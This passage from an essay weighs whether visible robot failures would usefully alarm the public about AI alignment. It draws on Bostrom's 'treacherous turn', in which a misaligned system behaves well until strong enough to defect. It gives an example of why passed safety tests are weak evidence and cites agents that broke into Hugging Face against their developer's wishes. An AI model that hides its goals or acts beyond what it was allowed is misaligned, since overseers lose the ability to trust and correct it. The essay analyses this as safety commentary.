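| People conclude that smarter AI is safer | American drivers' trust in full automation fell as robotaxis spread |
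| Warnings of catastrophe come from a few "doomsayers" | 73 percent of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival |

Bostrom correctly predicted how governments and companies would respond to accidents, but so far he has been wrong that the public would become more relaxed, which is encouraging for Herd. However, the worry in the last row comes much more from chatbots, job losses and researchers' warnings than from the machines Bostrom wrote about, and robots may still affect public opinion as he predicted. For example, a household robot that broke things in 2027 but rarely did in 2032 would look like excellent evidence that AI gets safer as it gets smarter.

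According to Bostrom, the evidence would be misleading, because a weak system with the wrong goals has good reason to behave well. If it didn't, people would correct it or switch it off. It might behave well only until it was strong enough to achieve its goals by behaving badly. Bostrom calls this change the treacherous turn. The turn could happen even if the system had not planned it. A system told to make its sponsor happy might do so by being helpful and earning money, until it became clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

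Good behaviour is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems. Suppose a trustworthy system passes a safety test 99 percent of the time, and a system that is hiding its real goals passes 95 percent of the time. Each pass multiplies the odds that the system is trustworthy by only 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04. Someone who starts at even odds and sees ten independent passes should be about 60 percent confident that the system is trustworthy. These percentages are invented, but a pass is weak evidence whenever both kinds of system would pass nearly every time.

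Bostrom's critics reply that today's language models mostly do what people ask, usually let people shut them down, and show no sign of a secret long-term plan, and that this is evidence against his view. It probably is, but it is weaker evidence if the models are not yet capable enough to benefit from such a plan.

Recent events fit neither side perfectly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a goal their developer didn't want, long before they were strong enough to get away with it. In Bostrom's story, the AI turns on people without warning. The break-in was a fairly clear early warning, as Herd hoped for, although it came from software rather than robots.

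### Whether anyone should want people to be alarmed

People who think AI could escape human control have reason to want the public to worry before that happens. Public concern could increase research funding, lead politicians to ask who can stop a system, and make it harder for companies to take reckless risks. Herd even suggests that, since people can't do much to slow AI down, they should perhaps speed up the spread of human-like agents while the underlying models are still too weak to take over. Educating the public this way would be risky, because the same work would improve the agents.

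Alarm can also speed up a technology's development without anyone intending it. The Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 frightened Americans. Congress passed a major education law within a year, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Chinese companies make nearly all of today's humanoids, so an American politician who sees an alarming video of one may well decide that the United States needs its own. Any money that followed would probably not go to safety. The Physical AI Safety Institute counts more than $18.7 billion raised by companies building AI models for robots, and puts dedicated funding for the safety of those models at roughly zero.

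New rules could also miss the alignment problem. *Open questions in physical AI safety* (2026) argues that current work on robot safety stops a robot from bumping into people or poking them, but does nothing about the decisions its AI model makes. After an accident, a hurried legislature would most likely require more padding and barriers, because they are easy to specify and inspect. Nobody yet knows how to write an equally clear test for a robot's goals.

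Concern about alignment could become politically polarized, which would be harder to fix than a badly written rule. Fear that AI will end humanity has already risen among American liberals but not among conservatives. If household robots became a symbol in that political dispute, people might judge alignment by who else was worried about it. Herd fears that public pressure could also push AI developers, whose caution matters most, further into denial.

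Another objection concerns honesty, since the public's worry could rest on a mistake. Herd expects people to confuse incompetence with misalignment, but doesn't see this as much of a problem, because they would start worrying about alignment and would be right to keep worrying once they understood the difference. Perhaps they would, but someone who fears AI because a robot dropped a pan would have reason to relax as robots became more graceful and reliable, and Bostrom argues that this is when the danger from a misaligned system would be growing.
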